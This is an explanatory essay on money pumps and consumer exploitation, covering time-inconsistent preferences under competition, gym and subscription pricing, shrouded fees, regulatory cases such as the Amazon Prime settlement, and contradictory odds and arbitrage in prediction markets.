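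In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) set out the assumptions this needs. Consumers know future prices in advance but can be wrong about their own future choices. Their preferences must also be time-separable, meaning the satisfaction they get from one day's spending doesn't depend on what they spend on other days. Finally, each extra dollar spent in a day must add less satisfaction than the one before.

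Separability matters because of step 2. Laibson and Yariv constructed an example in which separability fails and the consumer deliberately throws wealth away. In one version, the consumer cares on Monday only about how much they will have on Wednesday. They also know that on Tuesday they will save everything if they have $50 left, but spend everything if they have $100. A consumer who starts with $100 therefore does best, by Monday's standards, to give $50 away. Spending the $50 on Monday wouldn't help, because in this example spending on Monday also makes them spend more on Tuesday.

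Someone with separable preferences who has more money on Tuesday leaves at least as much for Wednesday, so they have no reason to give any away on Monday. The counterexample needs a rather strange person, and Selden and Wei found other preferences that rule out pumps without being separable. The theorem's assumption about prices is probably less realistic than separability, since nobody knows what food or housing will cost in ten years.

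The theorem also applies only to an economy in equilibrium, where supply equals demand for every good. Gabrieli and Ghosal showed that when preferences are inconsistent over time, there may be no prices that clear the market if everyone has perfect foresight and chooses what they want.

The theorem also covers only consumers whose preferences are consistent at any one moment, so it doesn't apply to the recruit in the dean's office, whose preferences are inconsistent. Competition would still help the recruit. Suppose each swap costs a dean 50 cents in paperwork, and the recruit would pay premiums of $20, $5 and $1 for the three swaps in a lap. A single dean could take up to $26 a lap, but several deans who could arrange the same swaps would undercut one another until the fee was 50 cents a swap, or $1.50 a lap.

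But competition wouldn't stop the recruit from trading around the cycle. It could even start them trading, by bringing the fee below their smallest premium. Competition removes the trader's profit, but the recruit still pays the real cost of every swap, as the taxi passenger does.

### When trading costs money

Transaction costs cause a similar problem for the consumer with three days' money. Under competition they made two trades that cancelled out, so if a broker charges $1 for each, they end up with their original plan and $2 less. They would have accepted much higher fees, since the single trader's profits show that they value the first trade at about $17 and the second at nearly as much.

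Someone who foresaw Tuesday's trade would not have paid for Monday's. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the same paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded more generally that when trading has costs, Dutch books are plausible only if inconsistent people also mispredict their own future behaviour. Most people who break their plans seem to foresee the problem only partly, so this condition is easy to meet, but the loss is limited to the fees and shrinks as trading gets cheaper.

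Nau and McCardle (1991) describe it as conventional wisdom that predation by arbitrageurs favours rational agents, so people should behave most rationally in markets with the most arbitrage. The theorem suggests that having many arbitrageurs can have the opposite effect. If they compete the price down to cost, an inconsistent consumer neither goes broke nor learns from painful losses.

The absence of money pumps from competitive markets is therefore weak evidence that the people in them are consistent. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, found something similar for prices. In the model, we can't tell from the price of an asset that people can resell whether their preferences are consistent over time, because arbitrage removes any trace of inconsistency from the price.

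### Fair prices and bad choices

The theorem guarantees that a consumer's final purchases are worth as much as what they began with, but not that the consumer likes them as much. Laibson changes the example so that the consumer starts with $250 for Monday, $200 for Tuesday and $150 for Wednesday. Traders compete, and a dollar on one day still buys a dollar on another. On Monday the consumer trades to get $300, $150 and $150, and on Tuesday they trade again to change the last two amounts to $200 and $100.

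The consumer has spent $600, the same amount they started with, and nobody has made a profit. But by the standards of all three days, the consumer is worse off than if the market had been closed. On Wednesday they have $100 instead of $150. On Tuesday they have the same amount as before and less to look forward to. On Monday they have an extra $50, but by Monday's formula this isn't worth losing $50 on Wednesday. The original plan scores 1.47 and the final one 1.45, with money measured in hundreds of dollars. This isn't a money pump, because Monday's spending went up.

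Foresight doesn't help this time, because a consumer who predicts their own behaviour knows that if they leave Monday's money alone, they will move some of Wednesday's $150 to Tuesday anyway. They would rather have some of that money on Monday, so they end up with the same $300, $200 and $100. They could avoid this by buying a contract on Monday that fixes all three amounts. Laibson notes that only someone who foresees the problem would buy one, that another trader might help them get out of it, and that a contract nobody can alter is risky if circumstances change.

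Competition can even lead sellers to design contracts around the customer's mistake. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe a model in which lenders compete until they make no profit. Each loan offers a cheap, quick way to repay, which borrowers expect to use, and a slower, more expensive one, which they end up choosing. Lenders compete away what they earn from the slow option by offering larger loans up front. Borrowers still lose, because they think credit is cheaper than it is and borrow too much. In the model, this happens even to borrowers who misjudge their own self-control only very slightly.

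Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, suggests that a market hasn't necessarily failed people who trade their way to a plan they dislike. He treats a person as made up of their selves at every moment. On this view, competitive markets serve people well because they provide every feasible voluntary exchange that those selves collectively want to use. The Monday and Tuesday selves each got a trade they wanted, and no planner had to decide whose wishes counted. Laibson's example is awkward for this view because every self ends up worse off, including the ones who traded. But the consumer's problem is that they can't bind themselves, and a market that sold good commitment contracts would solve it.

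### Buying because someone else did well

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study a different kind of mistake. Someone deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket asks one previous buyer, and buys if that person's experience was good. The paper shows that a trader can exploit such buyers, including in a market where people speculate in an asset with no intrinsic value.

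The lottery is the simpler case. Suppose a ticket costs $10 and has a 50% chance of paying $11, and otherwise pays nothing. On average a buyer loses $4.50. But half of past buyers made a dollar, so half of newcomers hear a success story and buy. Raising the price to $100 and the prize to $101 increases the average loss to $49.50 without deterring anyone, because newcomers who follow the rule consider only whether the earlier buyer came out ahead. A newcomer who asked ten past buyers how much they had won or lost would probably not buy a ticket.

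When an asset is worthless, any money a buyer makes comes from other buyers. In a simple example with made-up numbers, three quarters of past buyers made money, and each newcomer asks one past buyer at random.

1. A dealer offers Ann a certificate for $10. It will never pay anything, but Ann asks someone who made money on one, and buys.
2. Ann offers the certificate to Ben for $20. Ben also hears a success story and buys, so Ann makes $10.
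3. In the same way, Ben sells to Cara for $30 and Cara sells to Dan for $40.
4. Dan asks for $50, but the next newcomer happens to speak to someone who lost money and refuses. Dan gives up and throws the certificate away.
5. The dealer picks it up and offers it to someone new for $10.

Ann, Ben and Cara made $10 each and Dan lost $40, so together they lost $10, which went to the dealer. Three of the four can still tell newcomers that they made money, so the next newcomer is as likely to hear a good story as Ann was, and the market can keep going. If each newcomer has a three in four chance of buying, a run has four buyers on average and one of them loses, which keeps the share of good stories at three quarters.

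This is a money pump only in a loose sense. None of the buyers has a preference cycle, and each may trade only once. They lose because one person's result is a poor guide to the average, so the case is closer to the car with a hidden fault than to the recruit's contracts. The certificate does circulate, because the dealer gets it back after each run and can sell it again for as long as new buyers arrive, even if no buyer makes the same mistake twice.

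### Who can enter, and what they trade

| | Laibson and Yariv | Rubinstein and Spiegler |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers know | All prices, but perhaps not their own future choices | Whether one earlier buyer did well |
| What people trade | Goods they will consume | A lottery, or an asset with no intrinsic value |
| What newcomers do to the market | New sellers compete away any profit from exploitation | New buyers provide the money that earlier holders make |
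| What a consumer can lose | Nothing at market prices, though they may regret their choices | The price they paid |

Competition protects the consumer in the first model because a rival seller can offer the same thing for less. But a lower price does buyers little good when the product is a worthless certificate. To end that trade, someone would have to profit from knowing the certificate is worthless, usually by selling it short, which means borrowing one, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less.

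*Speculative Trade and Market Newcomers* (Klishchuk, 2019) models a market in which every trader arrives believing that an asset will pay $1 at some unknown date, though it never will. Some traders lose confidence as they wait. Those who are still hopeful will pay more than they think the asset is worth to keep, because they expect to sell it to a newer trader once their own hopes have faded. The price therefore stays above even the most optimistic estimate of what the asset is worth to someone who holds it forever. Traders who have lost confidence can refuse to buy, but they can't push the price down.

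The evidence that newcomers cause bubbles is mixed. Klishchuk cites a March 2001 survey in which 39% of investors over 60 thought shares were overvalued, compared with 25% of younger investors. Share prices were near a two-year low at the time, so this fits the idea that experience makes investors more sceptical. But Klishchuk also cites experiments in which inexperienced traders did not cause prices to boom and crash when they arrived, and argues that prices could stay too high without such swings.

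More sellers may not help when buyers rely on anecdotes, even if what they buy is useful. Szech models a market in which people choose specialists by word of mouth because they can't judge the specialists' quality. In one of the model's equilibria, welfare falls towards zero as the number of specialists grows. So whether competition protects buyers depends on their ability to compare offers, and adding sellers doesn't give them that ability.

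The markets for groceries, petrol and government bonds are probably the closest to Laibson and Yariv's, because many sellers offer nearly the same thing and buyers can see the price. Rubinstein and Spiegler's market looks more like the trade in penny shares, collectibles and crypto tokens that earn no income, when people buy because a friend made money. Many other purchases fall between the two. Customers may choose a bank account or phone contract in a competitive market, but once they have signed, they deal with a single firm, which can charge them for things they didn't think about when they chose it.

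## How do firms profit from inconsistent preferences?

Firms can profit from inconsistent customers by selling contracts whose final cost depends on what the customer does after signing, because many customers predict their own behaviour badly. This happens with gym memberships, bank fees and subscriptions, and it doesn't require the firm to take customers through a cycle of trades.

### Paying for visits that never happen

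Suppose a gym charges $10 a visit, and a customer expects to go 9.5 times a month but will go only 4.17 times. The gym cuts the price of each visit by $1 and adds a monthly fee of $9.50. She thinks the two changes cancel out, but she saves only $4.17 on visits, so the gym gains $5.33 a month.

If she doesn't start going more often, each further dollar off the price of a visit earns the gym another $5.33. The gym therefore earns the most by making visits free and charging only for membership. At $95 a month, she would still think membership was as good a deal as paying by the visit, but she would be overpaying by about $53.

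The two attendance figures come from *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, in which DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001. Two of the clubs charged $70 to $85 a month for an automatically renewing membership and $100 for a ten-visit pass. In their first six months, monthly members who paid full price spent an average of $75 a month and went 4.4 times a month, or about $17 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money with passes.

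The forecast of 9.5 visits is weaker evidence because it comes from 48 gym-goers interviewed at a California shopping mall, not from members of these clubs.

Suppose a customer joins a gym at $80 a month, planning to go 9.5 times a month for a year and to cancel as soon as she stops. Instead she goes 4.17 times a month and cancels 2.31 months after her last visit, which was the average delay among members.

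| | What she expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Months she pays for | 12 | 14.3 |
| Visits | 114 | 50 |
| Total payment | $960 | $1,145 |
| Cost per visit | $8.42 | $22.90 |
| Cost of the same visits with passes | $1,140 | $500 |
| Result compared with passes | Saves $180 | Loses $645 |

About $460 of her loss comes from the visits she didn't make, and the other $185 from cancelling late. Real full-price members who started on a monthly contract lost a similar amount. On average, they paid $1,423 in total, which was $614 more than passes would have cost. At $80 a month, they lost roughly $35 for each month of membership, compared with the $3 a month that an imaginary arbitrageur could have made from the average inconsistent grocery shopper.

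People on annual contracts lost nothing on average. Their contracts ended after 12 months unless they signed up again, which DellaVigna and Malmendier say limited their losses. But people who chose the annual contract also went to the gym somewhat more often, so the expiry date can't be the only reason. Monthly members paid extra to be able to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after a year.

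A customer who knows she is lazy might choose a flat fee so that the price of a visit never gives her an excuse to stay home. That could explain why she pays $17 a visit, but not why she keeps paying after she has stopped going. Cancelling took a letter or a trip to the club, and DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that a member with consistent preferences who had given up on the gym would put this off for four or five days at most. They think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, but accept that pressure from sales staff could account for most of their findings.

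The large losses also apply only to the 14% of the sample who paid full price. Employers subsidised many of the others, and monthly members overall paid about $10 a visit out of pocket in the first six months. A flat fee alone doesn't show that a gym is exploiting anyone, because gyms also have an ordinary reason to charge one, which is that an extra visit costs them very little.

### Prices that customers overlook

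In the second mechanism, the customer compares the advertised prices correctly but overlooks another price. The standard examples are ink for a cheap printer and penalty fees on a bank account. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* argues that a rival may not win these customers by telling them about the hidden price, because customers who learn about it may do better by staying where they are.

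*Shrouded Attributes and the Curse of Education* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2004) uses a bank as an example. Suppose an account costs a bank $50 a year to run. Half of the customers overlook a penalty for letting their balance fall too low, and pay $100 a year in penalties. The other half avoid the penalty by cutting their spending early in the month, though they would pay $10 a year not to have to. The bank collects an average of $50 a year in penalties per customer, so competition pushes the price of opening an account to zero.

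An honest rival now offers an account for $50 with no penalties.

| | Free account with penalties | Honest account |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who overlooks the penalty | Expects to pay nothing, pays $100 | $50 |
| Customer who avoids the penalty | Pays nothing, with $10 of nuisance | $50 |

Neither kind of customer switches, because the attentive customer is better off with the free account and the inattentive one thinks they are too. If the rival runs an advertisement explaining the penalty, the customers who learn from it will stay with the free account and start avoiding the penalty, so the rival will have paid for the advertisement without gaining any customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The free bank doesn't want to educate its customers either, because each one who learns about the penalty costs it $100 a year.

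The attentive customers get a $50 service for $10 of nuisance, and the inattentive ones pay for it. The banks make no profit in this example, but the arrangement still wastes an average of $5 per customer, because attentive customers go to the trouble of avoiding a penalty that the bank could waive at no cost.

How long this lasts depends on how many customers are inattentive. If their share is s, penalties bring in an average of $100 × s per customer, and competition sets the price of the account at $50 − $100 × s. An attentive customer pays that price and goes to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the penalty, which is still better than paying $50 for the honest account as long as s is above 10%. The honest bank would therefore attract nobody even if almost nine in ten customers understood the penalty. If avoiding the penalty took $70 worth of trouble instead, educated customers would prefer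 the honest account as long as s was below 70%, and the advertisement would work.

This theoretical argument explains how hidden prices can survive competition but doesn't measure how much firms make from them. Individual cases suggest how far actual prices can exceed advertised ones. In January 2026, US regulators alleged that the question-and-answer site JustAnswer advertised access for $1 to $5 while charging monthly fees of up to $125 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*).

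### Renewal without a decision

A subscription that renews automatically earns money from customers who do nothing, but the amount is hard to measure because a customer who keeps paying may like the service. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, solved this problem by looking at what happens when a payment card expires or gets lost. The customer usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the subscription, so doing nothing then leads to cancellation.

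One study used records from a large American card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in a normal month, but about 8% a month around the time of a card replacement. Spending on the new cards soon returned almost to its old level, which suggests that most customers hadn't moved their subscriptions to another card. The Danish competition authority similarly reported in 2022 that subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel if a payment failed.

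Einav and colleagues then estimated how long people would have stayed if they had reconsidered every month. In their first model, a subscriber has a fixed chance each month of thinking about the subscription, and cancels if it is no longer worth the price. The chance averaged 18% and ranged from under 5% to 50% across services. Someone with an 18% chance who stops wanting a $10-a-month service will make about 4.6 more payments before cancelling, wasting up to $46.

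In this model, inattention raised the services' revenue by 87% on average. The increase was 14% for one service and 230% for another, whose subscribers stayed for 14.2 months instead of the 3.9 they would have stayed if they had paid attention. In a second model, which assumed that people think about the subscription every month but find it a chore to cancel, the average increase was 120%. The data can't show which explanation is right, though Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more.

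The customers' losses are smaller than these increases in revenue. Someone who values a $10-a-month service at $7 loses $3 a month by keeping it, while the firm receives the full $10. The estimates also hold prices and the number of people who sign up constant. But in an experiment with a European newspaper, which Einav and colleagues cite, fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew automatically, evidently because some knew they would forget to cancel.

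Many people don't seem to know how much they spend on subscriptions. In a 2021 survey, nearly 90% underestimated their monthly total, and the average person spent more than three times their first guess. Researchers also found that inertia was stronger among customers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that the researchers took as a sign of low financial sophistication.

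### Why rivals leave these profits alone

Laibson and Yariv's theorem about competitive markets doesn't guarantee protection for people who choose the wrong contract because they misjudge how they will use it.

DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 gyms in the Boston area and found that 82 let people pay by the visit. This was the better deal and was on the same price list, but customers passed it over because they expected to go more often than they did.

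A rival could win over the customer in the worked example by selling visits at $8 each, since she thinks she is paying $8.42 a visit. But she makes only 4.17 visits a month, so the rival would collect about $33 a month from her. It would earn more by copying the $80 membership and charging $75. Competition would then lower her monthly fee without moving her to the contract that suits her.

Competition can also lead firms to return some of the money to customers upfront. If a service expects to collect $46 from each subscriber who forgets to cancel, it can spend that much on attracting subscribers, such as by offering free months at the start. People who cancel in time enjoy the free months at the expense of those who don't. The same transfer occurs between the two kinds of bank customer, and it gives attentive customers a reason to like the system.

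Firms keep some of the profit if they can cut the advertised price only so far. Suppose three quarters of the bank's customers overlook the penalty. Penalties then bring in $75 per customer, so competing banks would have to pay people $25 to open an account. Some people would open accounts just to collect the $25, and banks that fear this may offer free accounts instead and keep the $25. Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Behavioral Industrial Organization* surveys models of hidden prices like these, including what limits competition for naive customers and who gains when some customers are more naive than others.

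Some firms profit from solving the problem. Einav and colleagues mention several companies that sell subscriptions to a service that finds and cancels people's unwanted subscriptions. These companies avoid the curse of debiasing because they charge customers for the help itself and don't need them to switch to a rival product. They do need customers who realise that they have a problem, and those customers could forget to cancel this subscription too.

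### What regulators have done

The largest American case concerns Amazon Prime, a membership that includes free delivery and video. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and making it hard for them to cancel. In September 2025 the FTC announced a settlement in which Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers. CBS News' *Amazon customers can now file a refund claim* notes that Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

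The refunds come to about $43 per customer, less than a third of Prime's $139 annual price. Amazon first paid each person at most $51, but a revised order has raised the limit to $200. By September 2026 it had paid out over $845 million, and the FTC expects the automatic refunds to continue until April 2027. To qualify, a customer must have used Prime's benefits no more than 20 times in any 12-month period after enrolling. The order therefore treats low usage as a sign that someone didn't want the membership, much as DellaVigna and Malmendier used gym attendance.

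Amazon must also give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and the button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must let customers cancel easily, using the same method they used to sign up.

The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required every seller of subscriptions to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply. Rijo explains that the court objected only to the procedure, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with an economic impact above $100 million.

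The decision brought back a 1973 rule that covers only prenotification plans (Kelley Drye, *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*). These are plans like the old book clubs, which announced each month's book and sent it unless the member refused. In March 2026 the FTC restarted the rulemaking by asking for public comments. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the FTC included no draft rule in its notice and asked whether a new rule was necessary.

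American customers still have some protection. A 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires online sellers to disclose the terms before taking payment details, get express consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC relied on this law against Amazon. Some cities and companies have gone further. In July 2026, Bode reported in *click to cancel* that New York City had passed its own click-to-cancel rules. Rijo notes that since 2020 Visa has required sellers to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before a free trial turns into a paid subscription.

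According to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council and others had drawn attention to Amazon's practices more than four years before the American settlement. In July 2022, after discussions with the European Commission, Amazon began letting customers in the European Union cancel Prime in two clicks. The Commission did not fine Amazon or obtain refunds for customers.

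Einav and colleagues looked at a stronger remedy, ending a subscription every six months unless the customer actively renews it. In both their models, this would remove a little under half of the extra revenue from inertia. It would also annoy people who want to keep their subscriptions, so the researchers doubt that requiring a decision every month would be a good idea.

### How much of this is money pumping?

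Almost none of this is money pumping in the strict sense, because the firms aren't leading anyone through a preference cycle. The gym member has made a wrong forecast, the bank customer has missed a price, and the subscriber hasn't made a decision for months. People call all of this exploitation, and in a loose sense it is, since the firms choose their terms to profit from these mistakes. The outcome can also be as bad as a money pump's. The gym member's outcome is dominated, because she could have made the same 50 visits for $645 less.

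One way to tell a preference cycle from a misprediction is to correct the customer's beliefs and see whether the loss goes away. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the people in the mall to imagine that they expected to go to the gym five times a month, and 30 of the 48 chose ten-visit passes over a $70 membership. The other 18 may have wanted the membership as a push to exercise, in which case they knew what they were buying. The recruit in the dean's office had no mistaken belief to correct, and could pay even while knowing every offer in advance.

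Gym members may well change their minds from one day to the next, as the procrastinator does, but their preferences on any one day need not form a cycle. The gym makes its extra money because members don't expect to change their minds.

Subscriptions come closer to a preference cycle in one respect. In *Discussion*, a comment on work by Einav and colleagues, Strulov-Shlain observes that many people who keep a subscription wouldn't sign up again if it ended. They seem to prefer keeping it to cancelling, but also prefer going without it to signing up. A trader still couldn't take them through a cycle of trades, because they would neither cancel nor sign up again.

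A money pump works only if the customer keeps accepting offers, while a subscription earns the most from a customer who ignores them. Transaction costs stop a money pump if they are high enough on each swap, but a firm that sells subscriptions collects more when cancelling is harder.

Some customers do leave a service and later return. Einav and colleagues found that about 20% of accounts that left a service for at least two months came back during the study, which lasted about two years. Like the traveller who pays to spend weekends at the coast, these customers had the use of the service in the months they paid for, so this isn't a money pump either.

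Repeated refinancing looks more like a true loop. In a practice known as loan flipping, some lenders repeatedly persuade the same borrower to replace one loan with another, charging a fee each time. Suppose a borrower owes $10,000, pays only the interest, and refinances three times, each time for a 5% fee that the lender adds to the debt. The borrower then owes $11,576 and has received nothing in return for the extra $1,576.

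But this needn't involve a preference cycle. The borrower may not have understood the fee, or each new loan may have offered some cash or a lower monthly payment, which a person short of money could reasonably want. Stockbrokers who trade a client's shares back and forth to earn commission also produce a loop, but the broker makes the choices. Someone who trades in their car every year pays a lot to do so, but gets a newer car each time.

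To show that a lender had pumped a borrower in the strict sense, an investigator would have to establish that the borrower understood the fees, preferred each new loan to the last, and ended up back on the original terms. Loan records alone can't establish the first two. Lenders also have little reason to look for such a borrower, because they would have to discover one person's cycle and tailor offers to it. A gym, by contrast, can use a single price list to profit from everyone who overestimates how much they will exercise.

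## How often do the odds within one betting market contradict each other?

An exploiter in a betting market doesn't have to discover anyone's preferences, because the prices are public. Anyone can add up the prices of all of an event's possible outcomes and see whether they contradict each other. In some markets, contradictions appear almost every day, but the profits are usually small. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) estimate that traders have made about $1.12 million from such contradictions on Polymarket, a large online prediction market, or less than half a cent per trade across the 259 million trades they examined.

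### Why the prices should sum to $1

A prediction market sells shares in the possible outcomes of an event. For a football match, a Yes share in a home win pays $1 if the home team wins and nothing otherwise, while a No share pays $1 if the home team doesn't win. Polymarket will exchange a pair of Yes and No shares in the same outcome for $1 at any time.

The match must end in a home win, a draw or an away win. One Yes share in each outcome therefore pays $1 in total, so the three Yes prices should sum to $1. One No share in each outcome pays $2 in total, because two of the three outcomes won't happen. With n outcomes, the full set of No shares pays n − 1 dollars.

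Suppose traders bid 50 cents for Yes on a home win, 30 cents for Yes on a draw, and 25 cents for Yes on an away win, for a total of $1.05. A bid of 50 cents for Yes is the same as an offer to sell No for 50 cents, because a Yes share and a No share are together worth $1. An arbitrageur can therefore buy the three No shares for 50, 70 and 75 cents.

| Result | No on home win (50¢) | No on draw (70¢) | No on away win (75¢) | Total payout |
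|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | $0 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Draw | $1 | $0 | $1 | $2 |
| Away win | $1 | $1 | $0 | $2 |

The arbitrageur pays $1.95 and gets $2 whatever happens. If the prices are too low instead, the arbitrageur buys a full set of Yes shares, which also makes a profit of 5 cents if the set costs 95 cents.

### Who is being inconsistent?

The three bids in the football example can come from people with consistent beliefs. Maya bids 50 cents for a home win because she thinks it has a 55% chance. Omar thinks a draw has a 33% chance and bids 30 cents, and Zoe thinks an away win has a 30% chance and bids 25 cents. Each may have probabilities for all three results that sum to 100%, but they disagree with each other, much like the committee whose majority preferences form a cycle although no member's do.

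Maya, Omar and Zoe together pay $1.05 for shares that will pay $1, so as a group they have accepted a Dutch book. But each made a bet they liked at the price they chose, and one of them will win. Contradictory odds are therefore poor evidence that any particular bettor is incoherent.

Whoever left the mispriced order takes the loss. Maya could have bought No on both the draw and the away win for $1.45. The two shares pay $2 if the home team wins and $1 otherwise, which is the same as $1 in cash plus a Yes share in a home win. She would in effect have paid 45 cents for that Yes share instead of 50.

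A trader can lose more by leaving an old order in place when news arrives. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) explains that if news moves the price past an order, other traders will accept the order, and its owner will lose when the market pays out. If the away team scores, for example, someone will quickly sell Maya a home win at her old price of 50 cents. She loses to someone better informed, like the buyer of the car with a hidden fault, and this can happen even if the prices sum to exactly $1.

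However, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, a study of 588 million Polymarket trades, that successful traders tend to post their own prices, while unsuccessful ones accept prices that others have posted. Oliven and Rietz (2004) had found a similar pattern in *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made*. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange run by the University of Iowa, traders who set prices made far fewer mistakes than those who accepted them.

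In a market on the 1992 presidential vote, only 5.4% of new best prices made the odds contradict each other, according to a 1995 draft of Oliven and Rietz's paper. But when traders accepted a price, 37.7% of the time they could have got the same position at a better price by another route, as in Maya's case. These individual mistakes cost 10.4 cents each on average, or about $80 in total over three and a half months.

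### PredictIt and the Iowa market

A market's rules strongly affect how long its odds stay contradictory. *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets* (Stershic and Gujral, 2020) compared Iowa with PredictIt, a political betting site that Victoria University of Wellington set up in 2014. Both were academic markets that limited how much each person could bet, but Iowa charged nothing for trading, while PredictIt took 10% of the profit on every winning contract.

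On 6 April 2016, PredictIt's bids for eight possible winners of the American presidential election added up to $1.21. Hillary Clinton was at 60 cents, Donald Trump was at 19, and Joe Biden, who wasn't running, was at 2. Betting against all eight would have made 21 cents before fees.

The fee took a large part of this because PredictIt charged it on each winning bet without deducting the loss on the losing one. If Biden won, the other seven bets would make a combined profit of $1.19, and PredictIt would take 11.9 cents of it. The arbitrageur would keep 9.1 cents, the least possible if one of the eight won. If Trump won, the arbitrageur would keep 10.8 cents. By buying slightly different numbers of each contract, an arbitrageur could guarantee 13 cents, or about $113 at the site's limit of $850 per contract.

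If the cheapest contract costs 1 cent, the bids must sum to more than about $1.11 before betting equally against every candidate guarantees a profit after the fee. Below that level, the odds can contradict each other indefinitely without being worth exploiting. This was the usual situation on PredictIt by 2020.

| Presidential election market | Days studied | Days when bids exceeded $1 by over 5¢ | Days when profit after fees exceeded 5¢ |
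|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2016 election | 707 | 12 | 12 |
| PredictIt, 2016 election | 782 | 717 | 491 |
| PredictIt, 2020 election, up to January 2020 | 462 | 397 | 28 |

Stershic and Gujral estimated the bids from each day's last trades, which may have happened at different times, so some small gaps may not have been real. Such errors are unlikely to explain the difference between Iowa's 12 days and PredictIt's 717, because PredictIt's gap exceeded 20 cents on 433 days, while Iowa's never did.

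Iowa also made arbitrage easier by letting traders buy a full set of contracts from the exchange, or sell one back, for $1 at any time. An arbitrageur could take the profit at once and reuse the money. On PredictIt, traders originally had to put up money for each contract separately, even if the bets offset one another. In October 2015 the site began to require only enough to cover the largest possible loss across the linked contracts. Stershic and Gujral estimate that the available profit was about 55 cents per share lower after the change, controlling for trading volume and the number of candidates.

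PredictIt also listed more candidates, with 21 contracts on the Republican nomination compared with Iowa's four plus a "rest of field" contract. The available profit was nearly 4 cents higher for each extra candidate, perhaps partly because nobody could bid less than 1 cent for a candidate with almost no chance. The gaps also tended to be larger on days with heavier trading. Inexperienced bettors may have been arriving faster than arbitrageurs, whose bets the site limited, could correct the prices.

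### A tool that works in one direction

Since November 2023, Polymarket has had a tool that does half of what Iowa's exchange did. It converts No shares into Yes shares in the remaining outcomes, plus cash if the trader hands over more than one. In an example from Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets*, a No share in "Other" in the 2024 presidential election converts into one Yes share in Trump and one in Kamala Harris. The No share is worth the same as the two Yes shares together, because if "Other" doesn't win, either Trump or Harris must.

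In the football example, the tool turns a No share in a draw and a No share in an away win into $1 and a Yes share in a home win. It turns all three No shares into $2. The arbitrageur who paid $1.95 for them can therefore collect the 5-cent profit before the match starts and use the money again.

The tool doesn't work in the other direction, so an arbitrageur who buys all three Yes shares for 95 cents must find buyers for them or wait for the result, which ties up the money. If easy conversion helps keep odds consistent, contradictions should be rarer when the No shares are too cheap than when the Yes shares are.

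Gebele and colleagues reconstructed every change in the available orders during a sample of hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026. They counted a contradiction as an episode if someone could have traded on it at a profit after fees, however small. They found 2,098 episodes in which the Yes side was too cheap and only 36 in which the No side was.

Before late 2022, Polymarket used automated pools instead of orders from traders and had no conversion tool. Contradictions in that period were about equally common in both directions. This suggests that the tool may have caused the later imbalance, but so much else about the market changed that the comparison can't prove it.

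It is harder to say how long the contradictions last. Gebele and colleagues report durations for 624 episodes. Of these, 366 were already under way near the start of the sampled hour and still going near the end, so they lasted over 50 minutes. The other 258 were much shorter:

- The median was 16 seconds for the 253 episodes on the Yes side.
- The median was 8 seconds for the five on the No side, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

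These medians leave out the 366 long episodes. Those are more than half of the 624, so the median for all episodes must be over 50 minutes. But sampling whole hours exaggerates the share of long episodes, because a contradiction that lasts all day will appear in any hour the researchers pick, and may be counted more than once, while one that lasts 16 seconds appears only if they pick the right hour. Most contradictions may therefore disappear within seconds, even though most of those visible at any given moment have lasted a long time.

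### $40 million or $291,424?

Estimates of how much traders have made from these contradictions differ more than a hundredfold. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, put arbitrage profits on Polymarket at about $40 million for markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. For the same period, Gebele and colleagues' method gives $291,424.

| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
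|---|---|---|
| Yes and No shares in the same outcome | $10.6 million | Excluded |
| Shares in different outcomes of one event | $29 million | $291,424 |
| Shares in separate but related markets | Under $0.1 million | Not studied |
| Time allowed to assemble the shares | About half an hour | About 10 seconds before a conversion, or 10 minutes for a full set |
| Missing shares | Allowed if the outcome is unlikely, at an estimated price | Not allowed |

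The time limit matters because a trader can lock in a profit even when the odds never contradict each other. Suppose someone buys Yes on a candidate for 40 cents. Twenty minutes later, after the candidate has done well in a debate, Yes has risen to 55 cents and the trader buys No for 45 cents. The two shares cost 85 cents and will pay $1 in total. Saguillo and colleagues would count the 15 cents as arbitrage, even though the prices of Yes and No added up to $1 throughout and the trader would have lost money if the debate had gone badly.

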